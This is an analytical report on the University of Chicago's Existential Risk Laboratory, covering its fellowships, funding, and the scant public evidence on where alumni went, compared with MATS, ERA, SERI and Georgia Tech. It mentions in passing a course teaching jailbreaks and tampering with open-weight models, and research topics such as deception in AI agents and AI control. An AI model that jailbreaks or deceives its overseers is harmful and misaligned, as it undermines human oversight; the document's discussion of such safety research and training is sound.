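# UChicago XLab alumni: where they went, and the lab's role in training people for AI safety

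## XLab's programs and the people they admit

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), founded by the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, is a research and teaching initiative at the University of Chicago. It works on threats that could end human civilization or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. XLab runs a ten-week summer fellowship, offers an undergraduate class, supports student research during the academic year and organizes conferences. Many of its students work on AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, or on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should regulate and manage AI.

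Programs like XLab's are part of a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter a field. A placement is the job, fellowship or degree place that a participant takes up after a program. The placements open to XLab's participants depend a good deal on whom the lab admitted and what it asked of them, and both changed between 2022 and 2026.

### From a campus fellowship to a laboratory

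XLab grew out of a class and a student fellowship. In spring 2021, Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" online to more than 75 undergraduates. The University of Chicago Magazine later described the class as a proving ground for XLab, which was then still being planned.

The fellowship is in practice older than the lab. It began in 2022 as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, with a page on the website of the campus effective altruism group (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). The organizers offered 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research on AI and biosecurity. By spring 2023 they were recruiting as XLab for a 10-week program and described the 2022 fellows as their own, so someone who took part in the first summer could reasonably list either name on a résumé.

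The lab is now part of the Enrico Fermi Institute, in the university's Physical Sciences Division. Its nuclear program helped organize a July 2025 assembly where, UChicago News reported, 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts appealed to world leaders to return to diplomacy. Holz wants to create a new academic discipline with a degree program, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). The lab has a small staff. When the University of Chicago advertised for an XLab project associate in 2026, the listed duties included spotting promising students and connecting them with research opportunities, fellowships and mentors.

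### How the Summer Research Fellowship works

Fellows in the 2026 program began by choosing a research question, arguing for its importance and picking suitable methods. They had to find and approach their own mentor, an expert in their subject, with help from staff. Over the ten weeks, a research manager met regularly with each fellow one-on-one, and XLab ran workshops on forecasting, open-source intelligence and research skills. By the end, each fellow had to produce a substantial written product, such as a journal article, a workshop submission or a white paper. XLab intended the fellowship as practice for leading a research program, and contrasted it with a research assistantship, where a student works on someone else's question.

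Earlier fellows got more help starting their research. In *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*, the organizers told applicants that they did not need a finished proposal because staff and a mentor would help them find one. From 2023 to 2025 fellows could also work in teams, and in 2024 those with little experience could submit a literature review as their final product. These differences probably matter when fellows apply for jobs, because a hiring committee can judge an individual better from a paper with one lead author than from a literature review or a share in a team project.

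The 2024 terms come from the University of Chicago's *Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* and XLab's own fuller announcement. JoNeedsSleep (2025) posted the 2025 terms in *Call for Applications* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. That year, the University of Chicago offered its graduate students the same two stipend options.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
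|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI, biosecurity, extreme climate change, nuclear safety | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, "risk multipliers" such as climate migration | Same as 2024 | AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap |
| Applicants sought | Students with any level of experience | Students with any level of experience | Students in the US with any level of experience | Students and early-career researchers committed to a career in AI safety or nuclear security |
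| Stipend with housing and meals | $7,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Stipend for those housing themselves | $9,600 | – | $9,500 | – |
| Compute support | – | – | – | $4,000 for technical fellows |
| Planned cohort | 10–20 | – | 10–20 | 15–20 |

### What the admission rules do to the alumni

The largest change is in the kind of person XLab sought. Its example topics for 2024 included the governance of computing power, Russia's nuclear submarines, the cryptography of DNA screening, and seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war. XLab invited people from any discipline to test whether they liked this sort of research, and noted that some earlier fellows had done very well with little prior exposure to the topics or to research. An alumnus of that summer who now works on pandemic surveillance has done what the program hoped for, but would not be included in a count of AI safety jobs.

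For 2026, XLab wanted applicants who had already shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security, knew the field and its open questions, and could work independently. It reasoned that AI safety is young enough for a dedicated junior researcher to reach the frontier within months, and that very few people know both AI and nuclear security well. The program description no longer included biosecurity or climate. Fellows with technical projects had to have completed the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training program, or something similar. ARENA's free online exercises teach the programming and machine learning that technical AI safety work requires, often by having students rebuild the results of published papers. Applicants with policy projects needed no technical background, and XLab still urged people to apply even if they doubted they were ready.

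The lab had a practical reason to ask for technical preparation. Its team wrote in *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* that a lack of concrete technical skills had held back some of its summer fellows, and that many applicants had missed out on a place because they could not show the necessary knowledge. Fellows had only ten weeks to learn the tools and produce a paper.

But the stricter rule makes later careers harder to interpret. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. The terms of admission meant that a 2026 fellow who joins an AI safety team was already heading in that direction, while a 2024 fellow who arrived knowing almost nothing about the field may not have been. If a larger share of the 2026 cohort goes into AI safety, much of the increase could come from selection, so it would not be enough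 to conclude that the 2026 program was better. Admitting early-career researchers adds a similar difficulty, since some fellows may have held a job in the field before they came.

The money affects who can afford to apply. Fellows cannot hold another substantial job or take a full course load, so the stipend has to replace a summer's wages. Free housing and meals also let a student from another city spend the summer in Chicago without paying a second rent. The 2026 stipend comes to $1,000 a week, up from $700 in 2023 for fellows who took university housing. *Salad Days*, an essay by an early member of the university's AI safety group, puts the going rate for a competitive summer research fellowship at about $1,000 a week, with some paying far more, and internships at AI safety organizations at up to $100 an hour. At its earlier rates, XLab may well have lost some candidates who had other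 offers.

Technical fellows use compute support to rent processors and pay for access to commercial AI models. Experiments on large models can easily cost more than a student can afford, so the $4,000 should make it easier for recent fellows to leave with an experimental paper, which technical employers tend to look for.

Every fellow needs US work authorization, and XLab cannot sponsor visas. In 2026, eligible applicants were citizens, permanent residents and international students already studying in the United States, typically on an F-1 student visa. A student in London or Bangalore without work authorization could not attend, however good the proposal, but an American studying abroad could. Alumni are therefore likely to cluster in American universities and organizations, and finding few of them in British policy institutes, for example, would reveal little about the quality of the training.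 The visa may also limit which American jobs international fellows can accept after the summer.

In a cohort of 15 to 20, each person accounts for five to seven percentage points of any placement rate, so one graduate's decision to start a PhD could look like a trend.

### Other people who can call themselves XLab fellows

Summer fellows come from many universities and may have no tie to Chicago beyond their ten weeks there. Members of the undergraduate AI safety group study at the university and can spend years around XLab without ever applying for the summer program. The group hosts speakers, runs research and strategy groups, and offers its own fellowship, where students learn about AI governance, security and safety research. One of its founders told Physics Today that university students are at the start of the talent pipeline, and that the group tries to interest them in AI safety and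 help them direct their careers toward it.

Students at the university were meeting about AI safety before this arrangement began. According to *Salad Days*, an alignment research group first met one evening in 2022, after a dinner of the campus effective altruism group, when six or seven students walked to a dormitory and used the concrete stairwell walls as blackboards. They had no funding or mentors and weren't allowed to book a room. The author thinks these conditions selected for people who cared about the problem, and that comfortable retreats and good pay do so less. This is one member's recollection and nobody has tested it, but if the author is right, the early members might have entered the field even without the lab.

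The Second Look Fellowship, which ran alongside the summer program in 2026, has a narrower focus. Its participants replicate published AI safety experiments to see whether the results hold up. XLab keeps an administrative mailing list for the program. Its founder explained the reasoning behind it in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which starts from the complaint that nobody was systematically checking the field's empirical papers. Replicators first rebuild an experiment from the paper's description and compare their numbers with the published ones. Then they look for weaknesses that rerunning the original code would not expose. A claim may fail a statistical test, an effect may appear in only one family of models, or the baseline used for comparison may be poor.

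The founder proposed five criteria for choosing papers: influence on how people discuss AI safety, how much other research depends on the result, how likely it is to fail, the cost of repeating it, and how recent it is. One reader of the proposal objected that the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must already test any safety technique they adopt. The founder doubted that this happens much, and added that researchers elsewhere don't benefit from checks a company keeps to itself. Another reader asked for an example of an important paper whose flaws had gone unnoticed long enough to waste other people's effort. The founder offered one older paper whose authors had admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. This is a fair example of an overstated paper, but weaker evidence that a replication team would have saved anyone time.

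Second Look trains participants to run and explain experiments that someone else designed, so unlike summer fellows, they don't have to find a good research question. Its organizers planned to continue on a small scale in fall 2026, with one part-time undergraduate rerunning finished replications on newly released models. They see this kind of work as a step between an introductory fellowship and original research.

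These programs are easy to confuse when tracing alumni because all of them use the word "fellowship". An "XLab fellow" might have led a ten-week research project, replicated someone else's paper or taken an introductory course with the student group. The lab has also had funding for a postdoctoral fellowship, and some summer fellows stay on as affiliate researchers.

The XLab AI Security Guide also reaches people the lab has not admitted to any program. It is a free online course on attacks against AI systems and defenses against them, with coding exercises in which students reproduce a paper's main finding on a small scale. It starts with attacks on image classifiers and moves on to jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety training) and to tampering with models whose weights anyone can download. XLab's team expects the course to prepare students for the Summer Research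 Fellowship, the mentored research program MATS, or work with a professor. Someone who learned AI security from the guide and then found a job in the field would have received some of their training from XLab, but would not appear on any list of its alumni.

### Who paid for it

Most of the known money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It first recommended $207,000 over 18 months for the Chicago School of Existential Risk, as XLab was then called, to support a research fellowship for undergraduate and graduate students. This grant was almost certainly made in June 2022, the date Open Philanthropy gave for its previous support when it recommended its next grant to XLab.

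That second grant was for $285,000 and dates from May 2023, according to *University of Chicago* (2023) by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. A third, for $301,800, followed in June 2024. Open Philanthropy filed it under "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks, which roughly means getting more capable people to work on them. Two more grants, totaling $380,800, followed in May 2025. They were shared between the university and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles money and administration for university research groups. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) lists the university's share as $244,728, for independent student research "in AI and other existential risk areas". The money came through a request for projects that build capacity to address risks from transformative AI, so the funder's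 interest had moved toward AI a year before XLab narrowed its call.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks, gave a separate $380,000. Its grant notice, *The University of Chicago* (July 2023), covers a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer fellowship, with a minor in existential risk studies as the eventual goal.

These grants total about $1.55 million. The cost of a placement can't be calculated from that sum and the number of fellows, because the money also paid for courses and a postdoctoral position, and nobody has published a breakdown. The grants do show how much the program depends on a few donors. *XLab Nuclear Program Lead*, the University of Chicago's 2026 job advertisement, describes a small, grant-funded team and a post expected to last only as long as the funding.

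## What is known about where fellows and students went

A search of public pages found one summer fellow, William L. Anderson, whose next step in AI safety is clear. He was a fellow in 2025 and joined MATS, a mentored research program, in January 2026. Two other people with close ties to XLab also work in AI safety. One led its student group and the other helped found the lab, but neither lists the summer fellowship. More than 100 students have taken part in the summer program, and almost nothing is publicly known about where they went.

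### What the lab has reported

The figure of 100 comes from a Physics Today article published on June 25, 2026, in which Daniel Holz said that more than 100 students from around the world had taken part since 2022. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* gave June 15 as the planned start date for that year's program, so it is unclear whether Holz's count includes the 2026 fellows.

Holz's total is higher than XLab's recruitment plans would suggest. If the lab filled every planned place in 2023, 2025 and 2026, it had 60 fellows in those years, so the 2022 and 2024 cohorts must have totaled more than 40, or more than 60 if Holz left out 2026. XLab may have admitted more people than planned, or Holz may have included students the lab supported outside the main fellowship; a list of names by year would settle this.

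Physics Today listed some of the fellows' research topics, from deterring a nuclear-capable Iran to deception in AI agents, but none of their later jobs. The same article reports that the first class of about 30 in a new master's program at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work. It doesn't give numbers for each field, but not even a rough list like this has been found from XLab.

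The XLab organizers' 2023 call for applications linked to details of the 2022 fellowship, and their 2024 notice linked to a page on the 2023 fellows and their projects. A search for fellow, project and staff pages, and for any report on outcomes, found no record of placements. The lab may keep one privately, or may have published one that is hard to find. The funders' notices from Good Ventures and the Future of Life Institute describe what the grants were meant to support but don't report what earlier participants went on to do.

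The best evidence of what fellows gained comes from six anonymous testimonials by members of the 2023 cohort, which XLab included in its notice for the 2024 program. One fellow arrived with little confidence in their technical ability and expected to write a governance report. By the end, they felt able to start and carry out a research project "decently" and knew which skills to work on next. Another said the fellowship was more intensive and independent than anything they had done before and had taught them how they like to work. A third mentioned learning to question assumptions, work in a team and tailor a final product.

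Five of the six talked about the other fellows. One had known almost no one interested in existential risk before the summer and valued meeting people who had been in the field much longer. Another said that many conversations with the cohort gave them the basic understanding of AI they needed for their report. A fellow who worked alongside people with technical projects thought this was far better than trying to learn the skills alone. None of the other five comments compares the program with an alternative.

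XLab chose these comments to attract applicants, so it was unlikely to include a disappointed fellow's view. If the cohort had the planned 10–20 people, these six made up 30–60% of it, and the others may have felt differently. None of the six mentions a job or a further fellowship, but they wrote within about seven months of the program's end, when many would still have been students. Still, their comments about contacts are specific enough to be believable. A newcomer who leaves with a dozen friends in the field can ask them about openings, and those contacts could matter as much as the research.

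### Careers traced through public pages

A post counts as a placement only if it began after the person's time at XLab. Many biographies list several affiliations without dates, so it is often impossible to tell which came first.

The clearest case of someone going from XLab to another fellowship is Anderson, who spent summer 2025 at XLab working on the security of systems in which several AI agents interact, with Lewis Hammond as adviser. Anderson then moved to MATS, with January listed as the starting date on a version of Anderson's website from before the move. At MATS, Anderson works in a group on multi-agent security under Christian Schroeder de Witt, who runs a lab at Oxford.

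The two projects are on the same subject, so the summer at XLab probably helped. Anderson's other listed research covers different questions, such as how language models reason and generalize from their training. In 2025 Anderson also gave a talk on multi-agent security at an international conference on information systems and spoke at an XLab research seminar about "diffuse" attacks on multi-agent systems, meaning attacks that spread the harm over many small actions.

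But Anderson was a strong candidate before arriving in Chicago. Anderson completed the ARENA curriculum in summer 2024, before XLab began to expect that or similar preparation from fellows with technical projects. As an undergraduate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Anderson directed the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, which has more than 130 members, and did over a year of research on language models. Someone with this record might well have got into MATS without XLab. MATS is also a training program, so this placement is further training rather than a permanent job.

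Jo Jiao, the student AI safety group founder who spoke to Physics Today, has also been a MATS fellow. Her mentors there were Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, and her research interests include how models generalize from their training and how this can leave them misaligned. She says she co-started and led the group at XLab, and doesn't list the Summer Research Fellowship. She doesn't say when she was at MATS or when she led the group, so the two may have overlapped.

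A third possible move is into ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* contain 54 short biographies, and none mentions XLab. One fellow has a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago, but nothing in her biography connects her to the lab. Fellows often list earlier programs, including MATS and ARENA, so XLab alumni would have had good reason to list the lab. Few if any of the fellows from those two summers probably came through XLab, though earlier ERA cohorts could include some alumni.

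**AI safety organizations.** In summer 2026 Jiao interned at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, or methods for preventing serious harm even when an AI system is trying to cause it. Her project was on high-stakes control, where a single bad action could be disastrous. She listed this as her current work and MATS as an earlier position. She was still studying mathematics and philosophy at Chicago. The internship is a good sign, but it doesn't show where she will work after graduating.

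Isabella Duan has the most senior post of anyone traced. She is a senior AI policy researcher at the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the AI safety organization FAR.AI and became an independent nonprofit in 2025. FAR.AI's staff profile, *Isabella Duan*, describes her as a co-founder of XLab and a master's student in computational social science at Chicago, but doesn't mention a summer fellowship. Because a founder is already committed to the subject, her career is weak evidence of how XLab's training affects the people it admits.

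**Frontier labs and think tanks.** Before joining the Safe AI Forum, Duan interned at Google DeepMind and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research organization, where she helped develop ways to test the social effects of advanced models. FAR.AI doesn't give dates for these internships or for her work founding XLab, so she may have held them before the lab existed. No summer fellow was found at a frontier lab or a think tank.

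The search found no one from XLab at a government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and no summer fellow who had started a graduate degree after the program. The second result is surprising because many undergraduates who enjoy a research summer go on to apply for a PhD, and some fellows have very probably done so. XLab also admitted people who were already graduate students, and staying in the same department would not be a new placement for them.

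Coleman Snell may be another case. A profile on a draft website, *Coleman Snell*, lists a past "research position" at XLab and a past visit to CSER in Cambridge. It also says that he helped found an AI safety laboratory at Cornell, where he was finishing a degree in psychology and philosophy, and worked with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists before it announced the 2024 Doomsday Clock setting. The profile doesn't say whether the XLab position was a summer fellowship or whether it came before or after Cambridge. No second source turned up to confirm the position, so he doesn't count as a documented placement.

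| Destination | Summer fellows | Others with ties to XLab |
|---|---|---|
| Further fellowships | Anderson: MATS, January 2026 | Jiao: MATS, no date given |
| AI safety organizations | None found | Jiao: Redwood Research internship, summer 2026; Duan: Safe AI Forum, no start date given |
| Frontier labs | None found | Duan: Google DeepMind internship, possibly before XLab |
| Government AI institutes | None found | None found |
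| Think tanks | None found | Duan: Centre for the Governance of AI internship, possibly before XLab |
| Graduate programs | None found | Duan: master's student at Chicago, not clearly a later move |

### The limits on any placement rate

It is possible to work out what these cases imply about the share of fellows who stayed in the field. Suppose that N people took part, that k of them have a documented placement, and that m have definitely left. Nobody knows what the remaining N − k − m people are doing. If all of them have left, the share who stayed is k/N. If all of them have stayed, it is (N − m)/N. The true share must lie somewhere between the two:

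k/N ≤ true share ≤ (N − m)/N

Holz's count rounds to 100 people. Anderson is the only one with a documented placement, and no one is known to have left the field, so the share who stayed is between 1% and 100%. Anderson's placement is a further fellowship, so if only jobs count, the lower bound falls to 0%.

Holz was counting summer program participants, and there is no evidence that Jiao or Duan was one, so adding them to get 3% would be a mistake. If a second source showed that Snell had been a summer fellow and had gone to Cambridge afterwards, the lower limit would rise to 2%.

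Counting only the fellows who worked on AI would also change the numbers. In *Applications open!*, the 2023 call, the organizers expected at least half of that summer's projects to be on AI safety and governance, leaving up to half for other risks. If half of all 100 fellows had worked on AI, the denominator of an AI safety placement rate would be about 50. Anderson's case would then set the lower limit at 2%, and the upper limit would still be 100%.

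The gap between the limits equals the share of people whose whereabouts are unknown. If someone traced 40 of the 100 fellows and found 25 in the field and 15 outside it, the true share in the field would lie between 25% and 85%. Finding someone who left therefore narrows the range as much as finding someone who stayed, but alumni pages rarely mention people who left.

Of the 40 traced fellows, 25, or 63%, had stayed. Applying that share to the missing 60 would be reasonable only if people who left were as easy to find as people who stayed, and they almost certainly aren't. Someone applying for AI safety jobs has a reason to keep a website that mentions XLab, because the people reading it will know the lab. AI safety organizations also often publish staff biographies. A former fellow who now writes software for a bank has less reason to mention a summer spent on existential risk, and the bank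 is unlikely to have a page about them.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 30 of 100 fellows stayed in the field and 70 left, and that a search finds 15 of those who stayed but only 7 of those who left. Of the 22 people found, 68% are in the field, more than double the true figure of 30%. The limits calculated from the same search, 15% and 93%, contain the true figure but are too far apart to be of much use.

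People who stay in the field can also be hard to trace. MATS's short profile of XLab co-founder Isabella Duan lists her post at the Safe AI Forum and mentions earlier research on existential risk and AI governance, but doesn't name XLab. A search for the lab's name would have missed her without FAR.AI's longer biography. Fellows from 2022 and 2023 have had the most time to build careers and to replace a student fellowship on their résumés with more impressive experience. Anyone who went into classified nuclear work may have no public biography.

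The most recent fellows may not have moved on to anything new yet. The 2026 program was due to end on August 22, little more than three months before early December, and many of its fellows were presumably back at university by then. Anderson, from the 2025 cohort, didn't finish an undergraduate degree until that December. A second-year student who came to Chicago in summer 2025 would normally graduate in 2027, and could not have taken a full-time job by now without dropping out.

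## How XLab compares with MATS, SERI and ERA

MATS publishes far more about its alumni than XLab does, but its fellows tend to be further into their careers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview that their median age is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% already hold a PhD (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and ERA are more like XLab in its first years, when it trained newcomers to work on several existential risks.

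### How the programs are related

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes a six-week trial in late 2021. Hubinger, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, mentored every participant. Kidd was one of about five people in the trial, all nominated from an introductory AI safety course. He says Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang started the program and he scaled it up.

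SERI opened applications for the second round in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). Participants would read part-time for four weeks, try out a mentor for two weeks, and then spend eight weeks in Berkeley. The organizers wanted people who had already done technical research. They thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, and would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

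MATS's link with SERI then weakened. Open Philanthropy still described MATS as a collaboration with SERI when it funded the fourth cohort with a $428,942 grant, but it named a different partner, AI Safety Support, in a later pair of grants worth $2.64 million. MATS has been an independent charity since 2024, so its current results are weak evidence about SERI's training.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) still runs its own fellowship. For summer 2026, it offered students from first-years to master's level ten weeks of full-time research with a mentor, and Stanford's application site listed 164 active applications. The 2025 call, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, was open only to Stanford students.

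ERA grew out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which ran the fellowship before the team took the name Existential Risk Alliance. In summer 2023, ERA brought together 24 researchers for eight weeks to work on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Some XLab participants joined ERA's sessions that summer. Like XLab, ERA has since narrowed its subject, and its *Summer 2026 Fellowship* was a ten-week program on the risks of frontier AI.

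| | XLab | MATS | SERI | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Students and early-career researchers | Any adult; median fellow is 27 | Stanford students | Anyone |
| Size | 15–20 planned in 2026 | 120 in summer 2026 | Not found | About 27 a summer in 2025–26 |
| Subject | AI safety, nuclear security | AI safety, security and governance; some biosecurity | All existential risks | Frontier AI; separate AI and biosecurity program |
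| Mentoring | Fellows find a mentor with staff help | At least an hour a week with a mentor | Weekly advising | Expert mentor and research support |
| Published outcomes | No placement figures found | 75% of alumni in the field | None found | 27 selected alumni |

MATS can offer much more support than XLab. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, its fellows receive $1,250 a week, housing, and $2,000 a week for computing. XLab's technical fellows had $4,000 for computing for all of summer 2026. MATS fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and most who apply get it.

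The mentors probably matter even more. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and some of those mentors are researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A fellow may therefore spend the summer working for a future employer, or at least for someone whose recommendation a future employer will trust. An XLab fellow with a good academic mentor might learn as much about research but still have a harder time getting hired.

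MATS officially welcomes applicants with no AI safety experience, but few of them are likely to get in. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 126 offers among 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%. Kidd said people with research experience do much better in the program, and advised applicants to also consider other programs, including ERA.

### What MATS has found out about its alumni

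According to MATS's current website, 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and the program has had 631 participants since late 2021. In January, Kidd gave a figure of 80% for 446 fellows. He first said this 80% had permanent jobs, then added that some were independent researchers living on grants. The percentage may have fallen only because newer alumni haven't settled into work yet. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

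The best-documented figures are older and come from a survey MATS ran in early to mid 2024 of alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 people who replied (a 46% response rate), 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for the total of 78% that MATS reported.

Applying the bounds used earlier for XLab's fellows to MATS shows how much the missing replies matter. A 46% response rate means MATS had about 157 alumni to survey, and 78% of the respondents is 56 people. If every alum who didn't reply had left the field, the share of all alumni still in it would be 36%. If they had all stayed, it would be 90%. That range is wide, but much narrower than XLab's 1% to 100%.

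MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The results are part of MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of how the program selects its fellows. It is unsigned but almost certainly came from inside MATS, because its author had access to application records and mentors' evaluations. According to a note in one part, MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, someone called Sanyu flagged a fault in the application form. The manager who runs applications is Sanyu Rajakumar, according to the staff profile, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*. A remark about saving a problem to "project memory" suggests that an AI system did at least some of the work.

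The analysis breaks down 106 of the 123 respondents by cohort. MATS's table shows 90–100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, except for one with only six respondents, where the figure is 83%. That is about 101 of the 106 respondents, or 95%. The written summary gives a much looser "50–80%+".

The table also places between 50% and 100% of each cohort at frontier labs, which comes to about 86 people, or 81%. This is very hard to believe, because a third of the respondents were from the latest two cohorts, labeled 8.0 and 8.1. MATS ran the summer 2025 program from June to August, so many of them must have answered during the program or within weeks of finishing. MATS says 75 of that summer's 98 fellows went on to the extension, so few can have started a job at a frontier lab by then. The analysis may have counted a mentor's employer as the fellow's own, or treated any answer to the question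 as a yes. Neither column is safe to use as a placement rate without the original answers.

The analysis has a similar problem with what alumni credited for their success:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
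| Other | 6 |

Alumni mentioned skills most often, although according to the summary, connections and résumés "dominate the list" and skills came up less often. The summary is only defensible if connections, résumés and references count as one category, which has 75 mentions to 32 for skills, but that compares three possible answers combined with just one. In the 2024 survey, when MATS asked how the program had helped alumni get through hiring rounds, skills also came ahead of résumé value, at 49% to 38%.

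There is another mismatch in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, where the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree grows over time in the summary but falls from 44% to 35% in the table. The counts are more trustworthy than the prose around them, but they come only from people who chose to reply. If MATS invited all 446 of its fellows, only about 28% answered. According to the analysis, the survey favors successful alumni and its results should be treated as an upper bound.

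### What ERA and SERI have published

ERA names some of its successes but gives no placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 past fellows and lists 27 of them with their employers. Four are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, three at the UK's AI Security Institute and two at RAND, a policy research institute. ERA chose these people because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the list doesn't show where the other 170 or more went. Some of the list is also out of date. One person appears under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her profile on the same page gives her employer as Microsoft.

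In 2023, ERA staff published a post about the careers of six CERI and ERA alumni to help applicants decide whether the program would suit them. They wrote that the post was not meant as proof of impact and that the six were not a representative sample. They were working on a separate evaluation that they might publish, but a search did not find one.

The six careers were more varied than those in the later list. One former fellow was a data scientist at the European Commission, working on early warning of conflicts. Another had researched whether protests could slow AI development and wasn't sure about staying in the field. A third thought they very likely would not have had their current job without ERA. This is evidence that ERA changed that fellow's career, but it rests on one person's guess about what would have happened otherwise.

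The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has published even less about careers. Its website features fellows' projects from 2020 and 2021, but there seem to be no published figures on what the fellows did next.

### Does XLab work at an earlier stage?

XLab's supporters could reasonably argue that MATS is the wrong comparison. Jo Jiao told Physics Today that university students are at the start of the talent pipeline. If so, a program for them should expect many to go through another program before they start AI safety work, and some to leave because they find the work doesn't suit them.

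Zephaniah Roe, who recruited for XLab's Second Look Fellowship, made a more specific case in an online discussion with organizers from Georgia Tech. Roe gave the example of an impressive first-year student with no research experience, who has little chance of getting into SPAR, a program that matches people with AI safety mentors, because it has become so competitive. A university group can give that student a first project instead. Roe estimated that this qualifies the student for an AI safety job about a year sooner, though the path still takes three years or more.

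Roe acknowledged that this argument is weaker if AI advances very quickly, because three years may then be too long. Roe thought such short timelines less likely than most other organizers did, and admitted that this might bias the conclusion. Roe added that students who take short timelines most seriously tend to drop out, and that three at the University of Chicago had done so. It isn't known whether any of the three had been a summer fellow.

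The Georgia Tech organizers replied that they rarely meet the kind of student Roe described. Fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who want to do research with them have had no exposure to technical research. They thought it more valuable to help people produce their first published work on AI safety, which can lead to a full-time job much sooner.

Both sides could be right about their own campus, since a technical university probably attracts more students who have already worked in a lab. Neither side offered data on what happened to students afterwards, so the one-year saving is an experienced organizer's estimate. The two goals also overlap, because XLab's summer fellows have to finish a substantial written product, and those who publish it have done what Georgia Tech's organizers recommend.

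Roe's argument fits the Chicago student group better than it fits XLab's 2026 summer fellowship, which asked for a proven commitment to the field and technical preparation. The fellowship now seems to fall between an introductory course and MATS, and that change may suit the job market. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out, and that AI automation was raising hiring standards further. Beginners may need more preparation than they did when Roe made the estimate.

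### Georgia Tech's placements

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published more about where its students go next than XLab has. It reported that more than 15 members moved into paid fellowships and full-time roles in the 2025–26 academic year, which its organizers called an outlier. Destinations included MATS, ERA, the AI evaluation organization METR and Meta's alignment team.

The group accepted about 169 people into its introductory fellowships that year, 80 in the fall and 89 in the spring. The 15 people placed equal 9% of that total, but this isn't a placement rate, because some of them may have joined in earlier years and some of the 169 may have been accepted twice. Many of the 169 also barely took part, since technical groups had shrunk by half by the end of the course.

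The organizers found it hard to help people after the introductory course. Those who finished it generally weren't ready for a program like MATS, and few professors at Georgia Tech worked on AI safety. The organizers tried mentoring six projects themselves, but expected only two to produce anything publishable, and much later than planned. They said that neither they nor the participants had enough time.

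That is a problem for Roe's model, in which experienced student organizers manage the research and outside mentors need to give only a little time. Roe reported that the model had worked well in Chicago. XLab's summer fellows have an advantage over Georgia Tech's volunteers, who had to fit research around their classes. The fellows are paid to work full-time for ten weeks and have staff to manage them.

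### Why the placement rates can't be ranked

Even a perfect survey of every program would not show which one trains people best, because the programs admit different people. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and many of those it accepts could have found work in AI safety anyway. An introductory program takes people who are still deciding whether to work in the field, and they need longer to reach a job. A survey one year after each program would therefore favor MATS even if both trained people equally well.

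It would be more useful to compare the programs' counterfactual effects:

counterfactual effect = share in the field after the program − share who would have been there anyway

As an invented example, suppose 80% of a late-stage program's alumni work in AI safety, and 65% would have done so without it. The program added 15 percentage points. If an early-stage program places only 25% of its students in the field, but 5% would have entered it on their own, that program added 20 points. It did more for each participant despite its lower placement rate. Nobody has measured how many alumni of XLab or the other programs would have entered the field anyway.

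MATS has at least asked its alumni how much the program helped. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 8% said the program hadn't contributed to their progress through hiring rounds. Someone who enjoyed a program and now has a good job may well overestimate how much it helped, and the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly".

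Adding up the programs' placements can also count the same person twice. William Anderson went from XLab to MATS, which XLab could count as a placement. If Anderson then takes a job in AI safety, MATS could count that too, although the field will have gained only one person. Georgia Tech's total already includes people who went to MATS and ERA.

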